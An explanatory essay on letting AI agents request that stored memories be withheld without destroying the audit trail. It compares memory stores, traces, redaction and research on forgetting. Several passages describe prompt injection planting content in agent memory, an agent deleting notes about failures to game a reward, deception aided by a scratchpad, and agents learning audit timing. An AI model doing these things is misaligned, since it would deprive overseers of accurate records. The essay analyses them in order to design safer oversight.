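# Letting AI agents request forgetting without destroying the audit trail

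## How AI agents remember and what records they leave

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input at each step and runs the tools. By default, the model starts each task with no knowledge of the previous one, so many developers now give their agents a place to keep notes between tasks. These notes guide the agent's next task and may also be evidence of what it did in the last one, and these two uses can conflict.

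Suppose a company has an agent move customer records from an old database to a new one. On 1 March the import fails halfway and leaves several thousand duplicate accounts. Before it stops, the agent writes a note for later sessions saying that it had switched off the duplicate check to save time, that the import then ran twice, and that the check should stay on in future. A week later an engineer clears out old sessions, which deletes the step-by-step log of the import and leaves the note as the only account of why it failed. On 20 April the agent, now working on unrelated imports, asks its operators to stop showing it the note because it keeps running checks in response that the new jobs do not need.

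If the company deletes the note, it loses an explanation it may owe to a customer or a court, but the agent will go on reading the note as long as it stays in place. The company faces this choice only because it has been keeping its evidence in the file the agent reads from.

### Where an agent's past can sit

What an agent has done or learned can sit in five places, each under different control.

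| Place | Who writes it | Who can change it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's developer, through training | The same developer, through more training | At every step |
| Context window | The harness, from instructions, messages, tool results and the model's own output | The harness | At every step of the session |
| Summary of a full context window | Usually the model, when the harness or the provider calls for one | Whoever runs the harness, by replacing it or asking for another | At every step after it takes the place of the older text |
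| Memory store | The agent, its developers, sometimes its users | Anyone with write access | When the agent opens an entry or the harness inserts one |
| Trace | The harness or the hosting platform | Nobody, entry by entry, if the log is append-only; an operator may still delete the whole | Only if the harness feeds parts of it back |

Weights are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. An agent does not ordinarily change them as it works, so the import note gets into them only if somebody later trains a model on text that contains it. After that, removing the file would not be enough. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) proposes a method for making agents forget and treats external memory and model weights as two pathways that both need attention.

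The context window is the text a model can take in at one step, and the model does not control what the harness puts there. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how developers who use its Claude models can set rules to clear old tool results that are no longer useful from a conversation before the prompt reaches the model. The same kind of filter could hold back a note for any other reason, so no new technology is needed.

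A long task eventually overfills the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude writes the summary. The developer either requests it or sets the length that triggers it, and can supply the summarising prompt. OpenAI has a similar service that returns an encrypted item, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Either kind can be a derived copy, meaning text or data that carries information from an original item. If the agent opened the import note in the morning and the harness began withholding the file at noon, a summary made in between may still contain the lesson. Nobody at the company could read an encrypted summary to check.

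The memory store consists of files or database entries outside the model. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in commercial agents, distinguishes entries that a user asked for from entries that the agent stored automatically. It also distinguishes memory that users can see from internal memory that may stay hidden. The agent stored the import note automatically, and nobody checked it. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) identifies another weakness in such notes, which is that the agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Here the agent wrote down what seemed useful at the moment of failure, but an investigator might have wanted quite different facts.

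The trace is the step-by-step record of one session. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the company's version as an append-only log (new entries go on the end and old ones stay as they are) of every model call, tool call and result, from which a developer can reconstruct a whole run. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, each event carries the time at which Anthropic's servers recorded it, so the agent does not keep this record itself. The model can still retrieve parts of the log, for instance to reread what led up to an action, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains. To make the agent forget something, an operator who withholds the note would also have to block this access to the log.

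### Memory store and audit trail

An audit trail consists of the records that let someone other than the agent reconstruct what it knew and did. The import note is part of the audit trail because no better record exists. But maintaining a memory store well is bad for the audit trail. A developer tidying the store would shorten the note to "leave the duplicate check on", then delete it once new software made the check automatic. Both edits would help the agent's next session, but each would remove information an investigator would want, including the fact that the agent, not an engineer, had switched the check off.

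The note is also the agent's own account of its failure. A reliable history of the file can prove that the agent wrote these sentences on 1 March, but not that they are true. With the trace, an investigator could have compared them with the commands the agent ran.

*What should AI forget?* (2026), a user study of controls over AI memory, makes a similar point from the perspective of people who want something forgotten. Participants tested whether the AI had forgotten by inspecting memory interfaces, questioning it and starting new conversations, and one did not believe the AI when it claimed to have forgotten. The study recommends a record of enforcement that comes "from the system, not the model". Participants were protecting their privacy rather than auditing anyone, but the same reasoning applies to audits, because a model's statement about its own memory is just another model output.

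*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions. It counts audit records as part of that state, distinct from the memories an agent retrieves, and finds that the literature concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or relinquishing it. This imbalance is approximate because the survey is not meant to be a complete count of the field.

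### The memory store in Claude Managed Agents

Managed Agents, a deployed service in which Anthropic hosts agents for other companies, partly separates the two. A developer creates a memory store and attaches it to a session, and the platform presents it to the agent as a folder. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the agent reads and edits the files with the same tools it uses for any other file, and it has write access unless the developer chooses read-only. Every change creates a memory version, a snapshot that later edits do not alter. According to Anthropic's technical reference, *Memory Versions*, a version records, besides the text, whether the change created, modified or deleted the memory, when it happened, and who made it, which may be a session, a human user, or a credential under which other software acts.

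Versions belong to the store, so deleting a file does not delete its history. Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days after it is written, and keeps the recent versions of a live memory regardless of age. In the import case, the only version containing text dates from 1 March, and it is safe while the file exists. If a developer grants the agent's request by deleting the file on 20 April, the memory is no longer live and the version is already 50 days old. Under the guide's wording, the platform may then remove the version immediately, because the 30 days are counted from when it was written rather than from the deletion.

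The deletion adds a version, but Anthropic leaves its content, size and hash (a short fingerprint of the text) empty. That version records that someone deleted a file, when, and under which identity. Overwriting the note with one neutral line would preserve more than deleting it, because the file would stay live and the old text would remain in its recent versions. The guide gives no number for "recent" and advises developers who need a longer history to export the versions.

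Anthropic narrowed these assurances during 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Using agent memory* said that versions survive deletion of the memory "so the audit trail stays complete", and that the platform always keeps recent versions. By November, the guide said that a deleted memory's versions last only for the retention period, and that recent versions are always kept only for live memories. Over the same months, the capacity of a store rose from 2,000 memories to 10,000. The service is still in beta, and a company that uses it as an archive should expect the terms to change again.

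Developers can also remove content from the history with an operation called redact, which Anthropic recommends for leaked secrets, personal data and users' deletion requests. Redacting a version removes its text and the file's path, size and hash, but keeps the entry and the record of who did what and when. A developer cannot redact the current version of a live file until they write a new version or delete the file.

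A redaction can leave little information behind. When an agent makes an edit, Anthropic records the session that made it but not the user or key that started the session. In the import case, that session has been deleted. Anthropic's *Session operations* explains that deleting a session permanently removes its events but does not affect memory stores, which is why the note outlived the log. Archiving the session would have kept its history. If the company now redacted the note's only version, the remaining entry would show only that a deleted session wrote something on 1 March.

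Redaction also does not remove copies outside the store. When the agent opens the note, that session's trace records the tool call and its result, so the note's text is in the traces of later imports too. Developers and administrators can read these traces in the viewer that Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes. These copies add no independent evidence about the failure, but they preserve the text until someone deletes those sessions as well.

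Text from the traces can get back into memory. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents an experimental feature in which Claude reads a memory store together with up to 100 past sessions and writes a new, reorganised store. The original store is not modified, so it remains available as evidence. But a run that reads the April transcripts could write the lesson about the duplicate check into the new store, even after the operators had agreed to keep that lesson from the agent.

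### Asking for deletion and being able to delete

In the import case, the company must settle who may decide that the model stops seeing an item, and what must then be kept and for whom. The word "forget" makes these decisions easy to confuse because it can mean suppression, sealing, redaction or erasure, which differ in whether anyone can still read the content. The company could let the agent's wishes settle what the agent reads in most cases, while keeping the full note where its engineers and lawyers can read it but the model can't, for as long as its retention rules require.

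A forgetting request is an agent's request that a stored memory stop reaching it, and someone or something else decides whether to grant it. An agent with read-only access to its memory can only ask, but Managed Agents gives agents write access by default, so they don't need to. With write access, the agent in the import case could have overwritten the note itself, and its operators would have found out only by checking the version history or the trace.

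The agent's file tools work on the live files, but redacting old versions requires a separate programming interface and credentials. Anthropic keeps credentials out of the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's code runs, because it reasons that even narrowly limiting a credential means guessing what an increasingly capable model cannot do with it. An agent could redact old versions if a developer gave it a key or a tool for the purpose. Developers themselves can do much more, including deleting an entire store, with every memory and version in it, in a single call.

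Giving an agent write access to its memory can also give attackers a way to change it. Anthropic's June guide warned that a prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in a web page or message that the agent reads) could write malicious content into a store, and that later sessions would read it as trusted memory. The same attack could blank out a note. If the agent can only request deletion, the attacker has to get the request past whoever decides it.

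## Suppression, sealing, redaction and erasure

The four kinds of forgetting differ in whether the model can read the item, whether any person can read it, and whether its content still exists. In the import case, the agent's request concerns only what the model can read.

Suppression keeps an item in storage but out of everything the model can read. Sealing restricts access to a stored item to named readers, for stated purposes. Redaction, as in Managed Agents, removes an item's content but keeps its entry in the record. Erasure destroys the content in every copy, so that nobody can recover it. A company can combine these, for instance by suppressing the import note for the agent and sealing it against most of its staff.

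| Operation | Can the model read the item? | Can any person read it? | Does the content still exist? | Can it still influence the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | No | Yes, anyone who had access before | Yes | Yes, through what the agent has already done, and through any copy the harness missed |
| Sealing | Only if the model is a named reader | Only the named readers | Yes | Yes, in the same ways, and directly if the model is a named reader |
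| Redaction | No, though it may see that an entry existed | No | Not in that entry, but perhaps elsewhere | Yes, through copies elsewhere and past actions |
| Erasure | No | No | No | Yes, through past actions only |

The last column covers a separate question because an item can still affect what an agent does after the agent can no longer read it. Suppose the agent read the import note in early April and changed a default setting so that every import runs the full check. Neither withholding the note on 20 April nor destroying it would change the setting back.

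### Applying the definitions

*Privacy and audit*, documentation from the graph database maker Neo4j, describes an archive function that adds a marker and a date to old conversations. The function does not delete their messages or automatically exclude them from retrieval. The model and its operators can still read everything they could read before, so this archiving is not suppression, sealing, redaction or erasure. It becomes suppression only if a developer also writes a retrieval rule that excludes marked conversations.

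An instruction not to mention something is not suppression either, because the item stays in the model's input, the model has to read it in order to obey, and the instruction points to it. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, added an instruction to forget a fact to sessions in which an agent had already read it. On ordinary tasks, the agent still leaked the fact in 38% of sessions in one test set, 72% in another and none in the third, where the task never called for the fact. The researchers then asked the agent six probing questions, and at least one drew out the fact in every session in all three sets. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget was enough in 87 to 100% of cases.

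Those were small models, with seven or eight billion parameters. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, giving each the whole conversation, including the user's request to forget something. GPT-5.6-Luna withstood only 28% of attempts to extract that information, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash withstood 33%.

Some products offer real suppression. SurrealDB's *Forgetting memories* describes an agent memory service whose default forget operation excludes matching records from all later queries and chats but keeps them in storage for audit. Queries about an earlier date don't return these records either, although they still return facts that have merely gone out of date. An optional purge removes the content permanently. The service may then keep a log entry showing who asked and when, but it never stores the wording of the request, because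 that would describe what was to be forgotten. A purge still falls short of erasure as defined here, because it does not remove traces of the agent's decisions and responses, which have their own retention periods.

Criminal records have the same naming problem. In the United States, a sealed record still exists. Employers and the public can't see it, but courts, police and some licensing bodies may. Strictly speaking, expungement destroys the record, but legislatures use the word loosely. New Jersey's statute defines it as extracting, sealing, impounding or isolating records, which is mostly sealing in the terms used here. Federal law allows expungement in certain first cases of drug possession by people under 21, but the Justice Department keeps a nonpublic record so that later courts can check whether someone has already had this benefit. The law also protects the person from a perjury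 charge for not acknowledging the arrest, so it limits the record's effects as well as who can read it.

Sealing a criminal record is only a partial analogy for suppression, because it hides the record from other people while the person concerned still remembers what happened. Suppression hides an item from the agent it concerns, but other people can still read it. It therefore threatens accountability much less than the everyday sense of "forgetting" suggests, provided that the item is actually kept.

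### Derived copies

Suppose the company deletes the import note but leaves a weekly summary that repeats its lesson. The company has not suppressed, sealed, redacted or erased the lesson, because the model and the staff can still read it in the summary.

The summary is a derived copy, as are later notes, plans and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text so that software can search by meaning). According to Neo4j's documentation, embeddings, extracted names, metadata and logs may reveal information even when the stored message is encrypted. Suppression has to cover these copies too, because it concerns everything the model can read.

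Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how much information survives in summaries. They planted random strings in long chat histories, presenting each as a private token, and had software store either the raw messages or summaries of them. In the deletion test, which used 50 histories and two models, the string could still be recovered from a summary in about 20% of cases after only the raw record was removed. The summarising step had already dropped most of the strings, so the rate was about the same without deletion. Deleting the original did not remove the string from summaries that had kept it.

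Three remedies each reduced recovery to zero: rewriting the summary from cleaned text, deleting the summary, and replacing the string with a redaction marker. The marker is unlikely to work as well in a real note. A model cannot guess a random string from the words around it, but it can easily guess the redacted item if a note about duplicate accounts says that the agent "switched off" that item.

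A model might also produce a deleted fact by guessing or from general knowledge. To rule this out, *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents. One agent received an invented secret, built a summary of its memory, and then lost the original record. Its twin went through the same steps without receiving the secret. When asked one direct question, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of content. The twins never gave it. The summary joined the stored records word for word, so it always contained the secret. The figures therefore measure how often this model repeated a secret it could still read, and a more capable model might do so more often.

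Saleh and colleagues also tested whether models could recover information when no complete copy survived in memory. They split codes into a region, a word and a number, and left the parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the complete code in 62 to 99% of cases. When the number was missing, none of them produced the full code, though they usually still gave the other two parts. An operator who searches the store for the exact text of a suppressed note would therefore miss other records that convey the same information.

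Automatic scoring can miss such leaks. In one of the group's tests, the scoring program checked the wrong field for the answer and recorded no recoveries for two models, although their raw replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases.

### Provenance tracking

To withhold every derived copy, an operator has to know which items came from which. With provenance tracking, software records which earlier items went into each new item it writes. These links form a graph that a program can follow to find everything built from a given note, directly or through summaries of summaries. When Saleh and colleagues removed or rebuilt every summary with a recorded link to the deleted record, recovery fell to zero wherever they had found it before. This is the best case, because their records of origin were complete by design.

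Deployed systems track less. SurrealDB's service follows a record's descendants through at most four steps, so it could miss a lesson that had been summarised five times. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, records the source session only for memories that it collects automatically. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, when the system merges two memories, ordinary code rather than the model copies their origins to the merged entry. An operator can then remove the tracked memories from a chosen session.

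In OpenClaw, notes that the agent writes directly may have no recorded origin. These include the import note and later notes in which an agent repeats a lesson in its own words. OpenClaw's operation also does not touch original transcripts, untracked paraphrases or other agents' stores, and its documentation warns that an empty result does not prove that nothing related remains. A harness could narrow this gap by recording which notes an agent opened before writing a new one, but it would then flag some unrelated notes, since an agent may read one thing and write about another.

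Summaries with several sources pose a further problem. Suppose a weekly summary draws on the import note and nine unrelated notes. OpenClaw would remove the whole merged entry, including what came from the nine unrelated notes. *Agentic Unlearning* counts references and keeps a shared item as long as notes that are still allowed support it. The summary may then keep repeating the import note's lesson unless somebody rewrites it. The paper's formal rule is stricter than its description of the procedure and would delete the shared summary as well, so it is unclear which an implementer should follow.

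If the nine remaining notes still exist, it is better to rebuild the summary from them. A company that only wants suppression can then show the agent the new summary and keep the old one where the agent can't read it. The old summary is worth keeping as evidence of what the agent was shown in a given week.

The method in *Agentic Unlearning* first puts the item's identifier on a blocklist that the retrieval software checks, so the original stops reaching the model at once. It then starts the slower search for derived copies. If a company must keep an item, it can leave the identifier on the blocklist and skip the step that deletes the original.

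In ordinary practice, the one threat to provenance tracking is a summary that drops its sources. Ding and colleagues' survey points out that such a summary destroys the links a later deletion would have to follow. Only 66 of the 435 works they coded dealt with forgetting, and many of those treat it as decay, where old items gradually rank lower in search results but the right query can still retrieve them.

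Suppressed information can also come back after the cleanup. SurrealDB's software may create a new memory if a later conversation mentions the same matter. OpenClaw keeps a list of forgotten sessions so its automatic collection does not process them again. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that refuses to store the exact text of a deleted secret. The filter stopped an agent from writing the secret back into memory, but it could not remove existing copies, and by design it would let a paraphrase through.

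### Rebuilding a session without the item

Provenance tracking works on items that software stores separately, but a running session combines them. Once the agent has opened the import note, the model reads it along with everything else at every later step, so any later plan or reply may reflect it. Yao and colleagues therefore treat everything the model produced after that point as affected, because ruling out any one part would require tracing the influence of individual words.

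By their standard, forgetting is exact if the agent ends in the state it would have reached in the same session without ever seeing the item. They describe the session by the rule R(t) = F(R(t−1), o(t)), where R(t) is the agent's state after step t, o(t) is what it observed at that step, and F is the model together with its harness. The comparison state is the one this rule produces when the item is removed from the observations.

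The two histories are identical until the item arrives, so the state from just before that moment can be reused. Yao and colleagues' method, selective replay, uses a provenance graph to find the step where the item came in, restores the state from before that step, and feeds the recorded observations back in without the item. The model writes new plans and summaries during the replay. If a session has T steps and the item arrived at step s, the method repeats T − s + 1 steps. An agent that opened the import note at step 50 of 60 would repeat 11 steps instead of all 60. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no exact method working from stored states can repeat fewer steps.

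Selective replay was tested on 280 sessions adapted from three existing benchmarks. In each session, the agent learned a fact and used it in an answer, and sometimes also in a summary or a plan. Deleting the stored memory record did not change the leakage rate, which stayed at 86 to 100% depending on the benchmark. Selective replay reduced the rate to zero and reprocessed an average of 133 tokens (word fragments), compared with 1,235 for a full restart.

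A further test, the closest to the import case, measured what the agent did rather than what it said. In 30 episodes, each run with the options in both orders, the agent chose between two almost equivalent providers after its user had withdrawn an earlier preference against one of them. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. After deletion of the memory record, or after an instruction to forget, the agent still avoided it every time, a behavioural effect of +0.68. After selective replay, the agent avoided it 32% of the time, an effect of 0.00. None of the agents ever mentioned the preference, so a test that searched their replies for it would have passed all of them.

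The +0.68 comes from a test in which Yao and colleagues deleted the memory record while the session that had already read it was still running. A new session would start without that history, and would carry the preference only if a stored copy brought it back. For the import agent, the simplest option is to start withholding the note between sessions. Replay is worth the trouble when a long task is under way and restarting would mean redoing a lot of work.

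Replay also depends on conditions that often don't hold in real work. The recorded observations have to be the ones the twin would have received, which may not be true if a person replied to something the agent said because it had read the note. Replay also doesn't undo actions outside the session. If the agent has already merged accounts in the live database, replay returns it to a state in which it never read the note but leaves the accounts merged.

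Replay needs the log of observations, the provenance graph, and saved states of the agent and its environment. An operator who has deleted the trace cannot rebuild the session. This matters for the audit trail because, at least with this method, the model can forget properly only if somebody else keeps good records.

### What the agent can still work out

Other records may reveal a suppressed fact even though nobody copied it into them. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 456 invented secrets in long simulated conversations. In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. The user had stated this directly, but other messages together imply it by identifying the firm, its owner, her husband and his job. A deletion succeeds only if it removes every message that states the secret and at least one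 message from every combination that implies it. Each secret had about 16 such combinations. On average, removing three well-chosen messages would have broken them all, and removing five was always enough.

Zhang and colleagues measured success in two ways, across five memory designs and four models. In the first, they asked a question about the secret and let the system search its own memory as usual. In the second, which they call residual recovery, they gave the same model every surviving record that bore on the secret. After the messages that stated the secret were deleted, residual recovery was still 85 to 99%. They then had a model choose ten more messages to delete from twenty that the system's search had suggested, and residual recovery remained at 39 to 76%.

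The main obstacle was the search. The twenty candidates included only about half of the relevant messages, because many relevant messages shared little wording with the request. Deleting all twenty helped only slightly more than deleting the best ten. Offering more candidates while deleting the same number helped considerably more.

When the systems searched for themselves, they answered correctly in only 4 to 33% of cases after the same cleanup. Residual recovery is the measure that matters for someone who wants a medical diagnosis gone, since a determined reader may find what the assistant's own search misses. For an agent that has asked to stop seeing an old note, it may be enough that its lesson no longer turns up in ordinary work.

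Provenance tracking does not help here, because most of the revealing messages are older than the secret's disclosure and were not derived from it. In the import case, the database may still show several thousand accounts created twice on 1 March, and the agent could infer much of what happened. Withholding everything that supports the inference would deprive the agent of records it needs for its job. It seems more sensible to limit suppression to the note and its derived copies, and to tell whoever decides the request that the agent may still work out the rest.

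### Requests that never reach the store

A well-designed deletion function is useless if a request doesn't trigger it. Xie and colleagues put 135 forgetting requests into 50 simulated dialogues and gave the dialogues to six memory systems, each running on up to three models. A second version of each dialogue left the requests out, so that the researchers could credit a system with forgetting only when it had stored the information in the first place.

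No system handled more than 1.5% of the requests correctly from start to finish, and most handled none. To pass, a system had to answer every question about the request correctly, resist every attempt at extraction, and still recall three unrelated facts from the same dialogue. The systems did better on single direct questions, but none scored above 41%.

In most of the systems, a request to forget could not reach the stored records. The simplest system stored the request itself as another memory. Another condensed each stretch of conversation into notes and never edited them afterwards. LangMem did delete things, but when it ran on GPT-5.6-Luna it removed too much, including a street address that nobody had asked it to forget. Agents should therefore request forgetting by calling a specific function that names the item, rather than by leaving a sentence in a conversation or a note that somebody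 might not act on.

### Requests that come from the agent

These experiments mostly simulate a user who wants private information gone. Yao and colleagues leave open who makes the request, and mention users, platforms and software that detects planted instructions, but not the agent itself. Hiding an item works the same way whoever asks, so the findings on summaries and running sessions should also apply to an agent's requests. The findings on attacks apply less well, because a user's secret has to be protected from people trying to extract it, whereas an agent's note mainly has to be kept from interfering with the agent's work.

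However, an agent may have tools that the simulated assistants lacked. It could search its old traces, or come across a suppressed note while looking through a folder for something else. None of the experiments allowed this. They also used short facts, codes and preferences rather than lessons about how to do a job, which an agent may have spread through its plans, scripts and settings. Nor did they examine what happens when the agent can see that something is missing. That is worth testing because Yao and colleagues easily got a fact back by asking what the agent had been told to forget.

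The experiments also checked only whether the information had gone, not whether an investigator could still reconstruct events afterwards. A fuller test would give an agent a lesson like the one in the import note, let it work for several sessions, and then grant its request to forget the lesson. The researchers would compare its later choices with those of an otherwise identical agent that never had the lesson, while a separate team tried to establish from the sealed records what had gone wrong on 1 March.

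## Why an agent might ask to forget, and what weight the request has

Before hiding a note from an agent, an operator has to decide whether the agent has given a good reason. In the import case, the agent asked because the note made it run checks the new jobs did not need. An agent might also object that a note contains personal details its work does not require, or that reading the note harms it. An operator can test a claim about performance and check a claim about personal details by reading the note, but nobody yet knows how to check a claim of harm.

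### Memories that make the agent work worse

A note can mislead an agent because it is outdated, was false from the start, or was planted by an attacker. A true and current note can also mislead. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) imagines a household robot that watches its owner fetch sugar from the flat next door. When someone later asks the robot to bake cookies, it tries to fetch sugar from there too, because it never understood that the owner had asked the neighbour's permission.

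In one small experiment, a memory changed how a language model wrote about a situation the memory did not describe. For *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) had the model continue a story set on a quiet street after sunset. In some runs, the prompt began with a note that the character had been to places like this before and had been robbed, bitten by a dog and hurt in a fall. A second model, which did not know which stories came with the note, rated how threatening each story was from 1 to 10. The average was 3.45 without the note and 6.60 with it. The storytelling model was tiny (one billion parameters), so the result is weak evidence about an agent that migrates databases. But the import agent had the same kind of complaint, that it was applying caution learned on one job to jobs that might not need it.

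Granting the request is justified only if the note causes the damage, the agent is in a position to know this, and withholding the note is the right remedy.

The note may be harmless. The extra checks slow the new imports down, but they may be catching duplicates. The operator can find out by running a sample of recent jobs on test data, with and without the note, and comparing both the errors and the time taken.

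An agent is poorly placed to judge whether it would do better without a note, because it has seen only the runs in which it had the note. It also can't foresee which notes later tasks will need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 lists, among the model's shortcomings, a case in which it risked disrupting a meeting because it had not checked its memory, which contained a solution. A request to forget is even harder to assess when an attacker planted the note, because the attacker may also have caused the request.

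Whether withholding a note is the right fix depends on what is wrong with it. A stale note usually needs a narrower scope or an end date. A false note needs correcting, because an agent that stops seeing it may make the same mistake again from the same source. A planted note should stop reaching the model at once, and the operator should keep a copy as evidence of the attack. For the import note, the best fix may be to add a sentence limiting it to imports from the old database. The operator should therefore treat such a request as a fault report and investigate it without assuming that withholding is the right fix.

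### Information about people that the agent does not need

Suppose a customer service agent has stored a note that a customer paid late because of a divorce. Months later, the customer asks about delivery times. The note concerns an identifiable person, the agent has no use for it, and as long as the model can read it, the model may repeat it. DeChant describes several parties that might exploit such memories: a household member who uses a robot to spy on the others, a company that collects commercial information through agents it rents out, and a government looking for political dissent.

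An agent that asks to forget something because it has no use for it is predicting future needs, and it may be wrong. A note about a nut allergy looks irrelevant until the customer orders food. The customer may also want the agent to remember a divorce so they don't have to explain it again. The operator can ask the customer whether to keep the information, which the agent may not have the authority to do.

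Suppression also leaves the note where employees can open it and intruders can steal it. If the customer has a legal right to have the data destroyed, suppression is not enough, and that right applies whether or not an agent has asked.

The agent's request alerts people to lines they might otherwise miss. The agent may be the only reader that ever comes across the line about the divorce, so it makes sense to let it flag such lines, even though it should not decide what happens to them.

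### Harm to the agent

Some philosophers and developers think that AI systems may have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for the systems themselves. If so, a note about an abusive exchange might harm an agent each time the harness adds it to the model's context. The argument for considering the agent's request then needs only the cautious principle that we should prevent a possible harm when we easily can, even without proof of it. *Claude's Right to Die?* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) compares this caution to not eating fish because one is unsure whether fish have interests that matter morally.

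The premise that agents have welfare is the most disputed. Goldstein and Lederman report that, outside a small field of specialists, the dominant opinion is that AI systems clearly have none. Anthropic, which has published more on the question than most developers, remains "deeply uncertain". Its assessments do not address whether the model has conscious experience, and on many accounts moral status depends on that.

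Even if agents have welfare, it doesn't follow that a stored note can hurt one. Glover points out that current memory systems record what happened but not the internal state that went with it, which vanishes when the conversation ends. Any harm would have to arise afresh when the model reads the note, as it might with any unpleasant text. Goldstein and Lederman argue that each conversation involves a separate individual. On that view, an agent that reads in April about abuse in March is reading about what happened to somebody else. Reading it might still be bad for the agent, but it would be much less like a person reliving a trauma.

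Suppressing a note so that the agent can no longer read it has few drawbacks, but erasing it often has more, because other people may need the record. Erasure also helps the agent no more than suppression does, since a note can harm the agent only by reaching the model. The welfare argument therefore gives an operator some reason to suppress a note but no reason to destroy it.

### What models answer when asked

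Anthropic interviews its models about their circumstances before releasing them. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, another Claude model conducted about 40 interviews on each of 41 opening questions, varying its style and persona. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 said it wanted some kind of memory and feedback on how its actions affect users, so that it could learn from its mistakes. It also said it wanted the ability to end conversations with abusive users, which it described as a minimal form of control rather than relief from distress. It did not ask for rights, power or persistence.

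The answers had hardly changed by September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. In another test, researchers had this model choose between changing its own situation and being more helpful to users. It chose to change its own situation in 25% of cases, and almost never when the alternative was to spare people anything worse than a brief annoyance. One of the changes it chose most often was to be told about its own harmful mistakes.

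Anthropic's summaries of these interviews mention no wish to forget. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents at length, reported that the welfare assessment for the newer Mythos 5.2 held few surprises (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), and a wish to forget would probably have surprised him.

Mythos 5.1's silence about forgetting in its interviews proves little, because no question on the published list asks whether there is anything it would rather not keep. Interviewers asked for its view on not remembering a conversation after it ends, and whether it would want persistent memory. Open questions about what it wants for its own sake gave it a chance to raise the subject, but none concerned particular notes from past work. An agent that has spent months reading a file of its own failures might answer differently.

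Anthropic also used software to grade the emotional tone of about 20,000 of Mythos 5.1's chat conversations and as many coding sessions. The tone was negative in 1.5% of the chats. Failed tasks accounted for 90% of those, and abusive users for 8%. The tone was negative in about 0.7% of the coding sessions, always because of a failed task. If these displays reflect anything unpleasant for the model, the unpleasant memories would mostly be records of failure. Those records, which include the import note, are also the ones an investigator is most likely to need.

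There are several reasons to distrust what a model reports about itself, whether contentment or distress, and one is that training shapes its answers. In 94% of responses, Mythos 5.1 raised the possibility that it was answering positively only because of its training, and in 90% it added that it has little ability to observe its own workings. When Anthropic interviewed unfinished versions of the model, one answered that it would soften criticism of the company because "the audience is also the trainer". Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, responded to welfare questions as if someone had trained it how to respond.

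The answers also change with what the model has just read. After Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a draft of its own system card and a large set of internal documents, the model's estimate of the chance that it deserves moral consideration fell to between 15 and 35%. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, called this "stacking the deck". In a conversation with Goldstein and Lederman, Claude at first called the option of ending chats a reasonable safeguard, but became unsure after they suggested that using it might resemble suicide.

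Some evidence does support models' self-reports. Mythos 5.1 gave much the same answers in repeated interviews, and interviewers who pushed it towards a positive or a negative view shifted its self-ratings by only 0.69 points on a seven-point scale. For Mythos 5, Anthropic also measured internal activity associated with emotions and found that it correlated with the model's ratings, which is better evidence than the ratings alone. But a model that had learned to give contented answers might also give them consistently and show the matching internal activity.

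An operator who receives a request on welfare grounds should therefore give it a little weight, enough to justify an easy, reversible step. The same doubts apply to an agent that never complains, so the absence of requests doesn't prove that its memories are harmless to it.

### DeChant's rule against agents editing their memories

DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, would not let agents touch their memories at all. The rule is one of four principles for agents that remember their own past:

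- People should be able to interpret the memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
- The format should let users detach memories from the rest of the system.
- Agents should not be able to add, delete or change their memories.

DeChant's reason for the last principle is reward hacking, in which a system in training scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Suppose a developer rewards the import agent for every import it reports as clean, and the agent compiles the report from its notes. The agent can raise its score by running cleaner imports or by deleting its notes about bad ones. Deleting notes is much easier, so training is likely to reinforce it, even if the agent has no plan to deceive.

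A request differs from an edit because somebody else can refuse it. This prevents the agent from raising its score by forgetting, but only under two conditions. First, the person or program that decides must examine each request, because automatic approval would make a request equivalent to an edit. Second, the developer must compute the score from the full record rather than from what the agent can still see. Otherwise the agent could honestly report that it knew of no failed imports and collect the reward, even though the note about them was still in storage. If both conditions hold, DeChant's argument rules out unilateral edits but not requests.

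DeChant's other arguments give operators their own reasons to withhold memories. An agent can keep up a complicated deception only if it remembers what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for notes. An agent with a long memory might also learn when safety audits tend to happen. Its own history is the easiest kind of information to keep from it, because it can't look that up on the internet.

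DeChant wants users to have complete control over what an agent retains, including the power to delete whole episodes, but this principle needs a limit. In the import case, the user is the company, and complete control would let it destroy an explanation it may owe a customer. Letting the company withhold episodes from the agent instead of deleting them would give it most of what DeChant wants users to have, without that risk.

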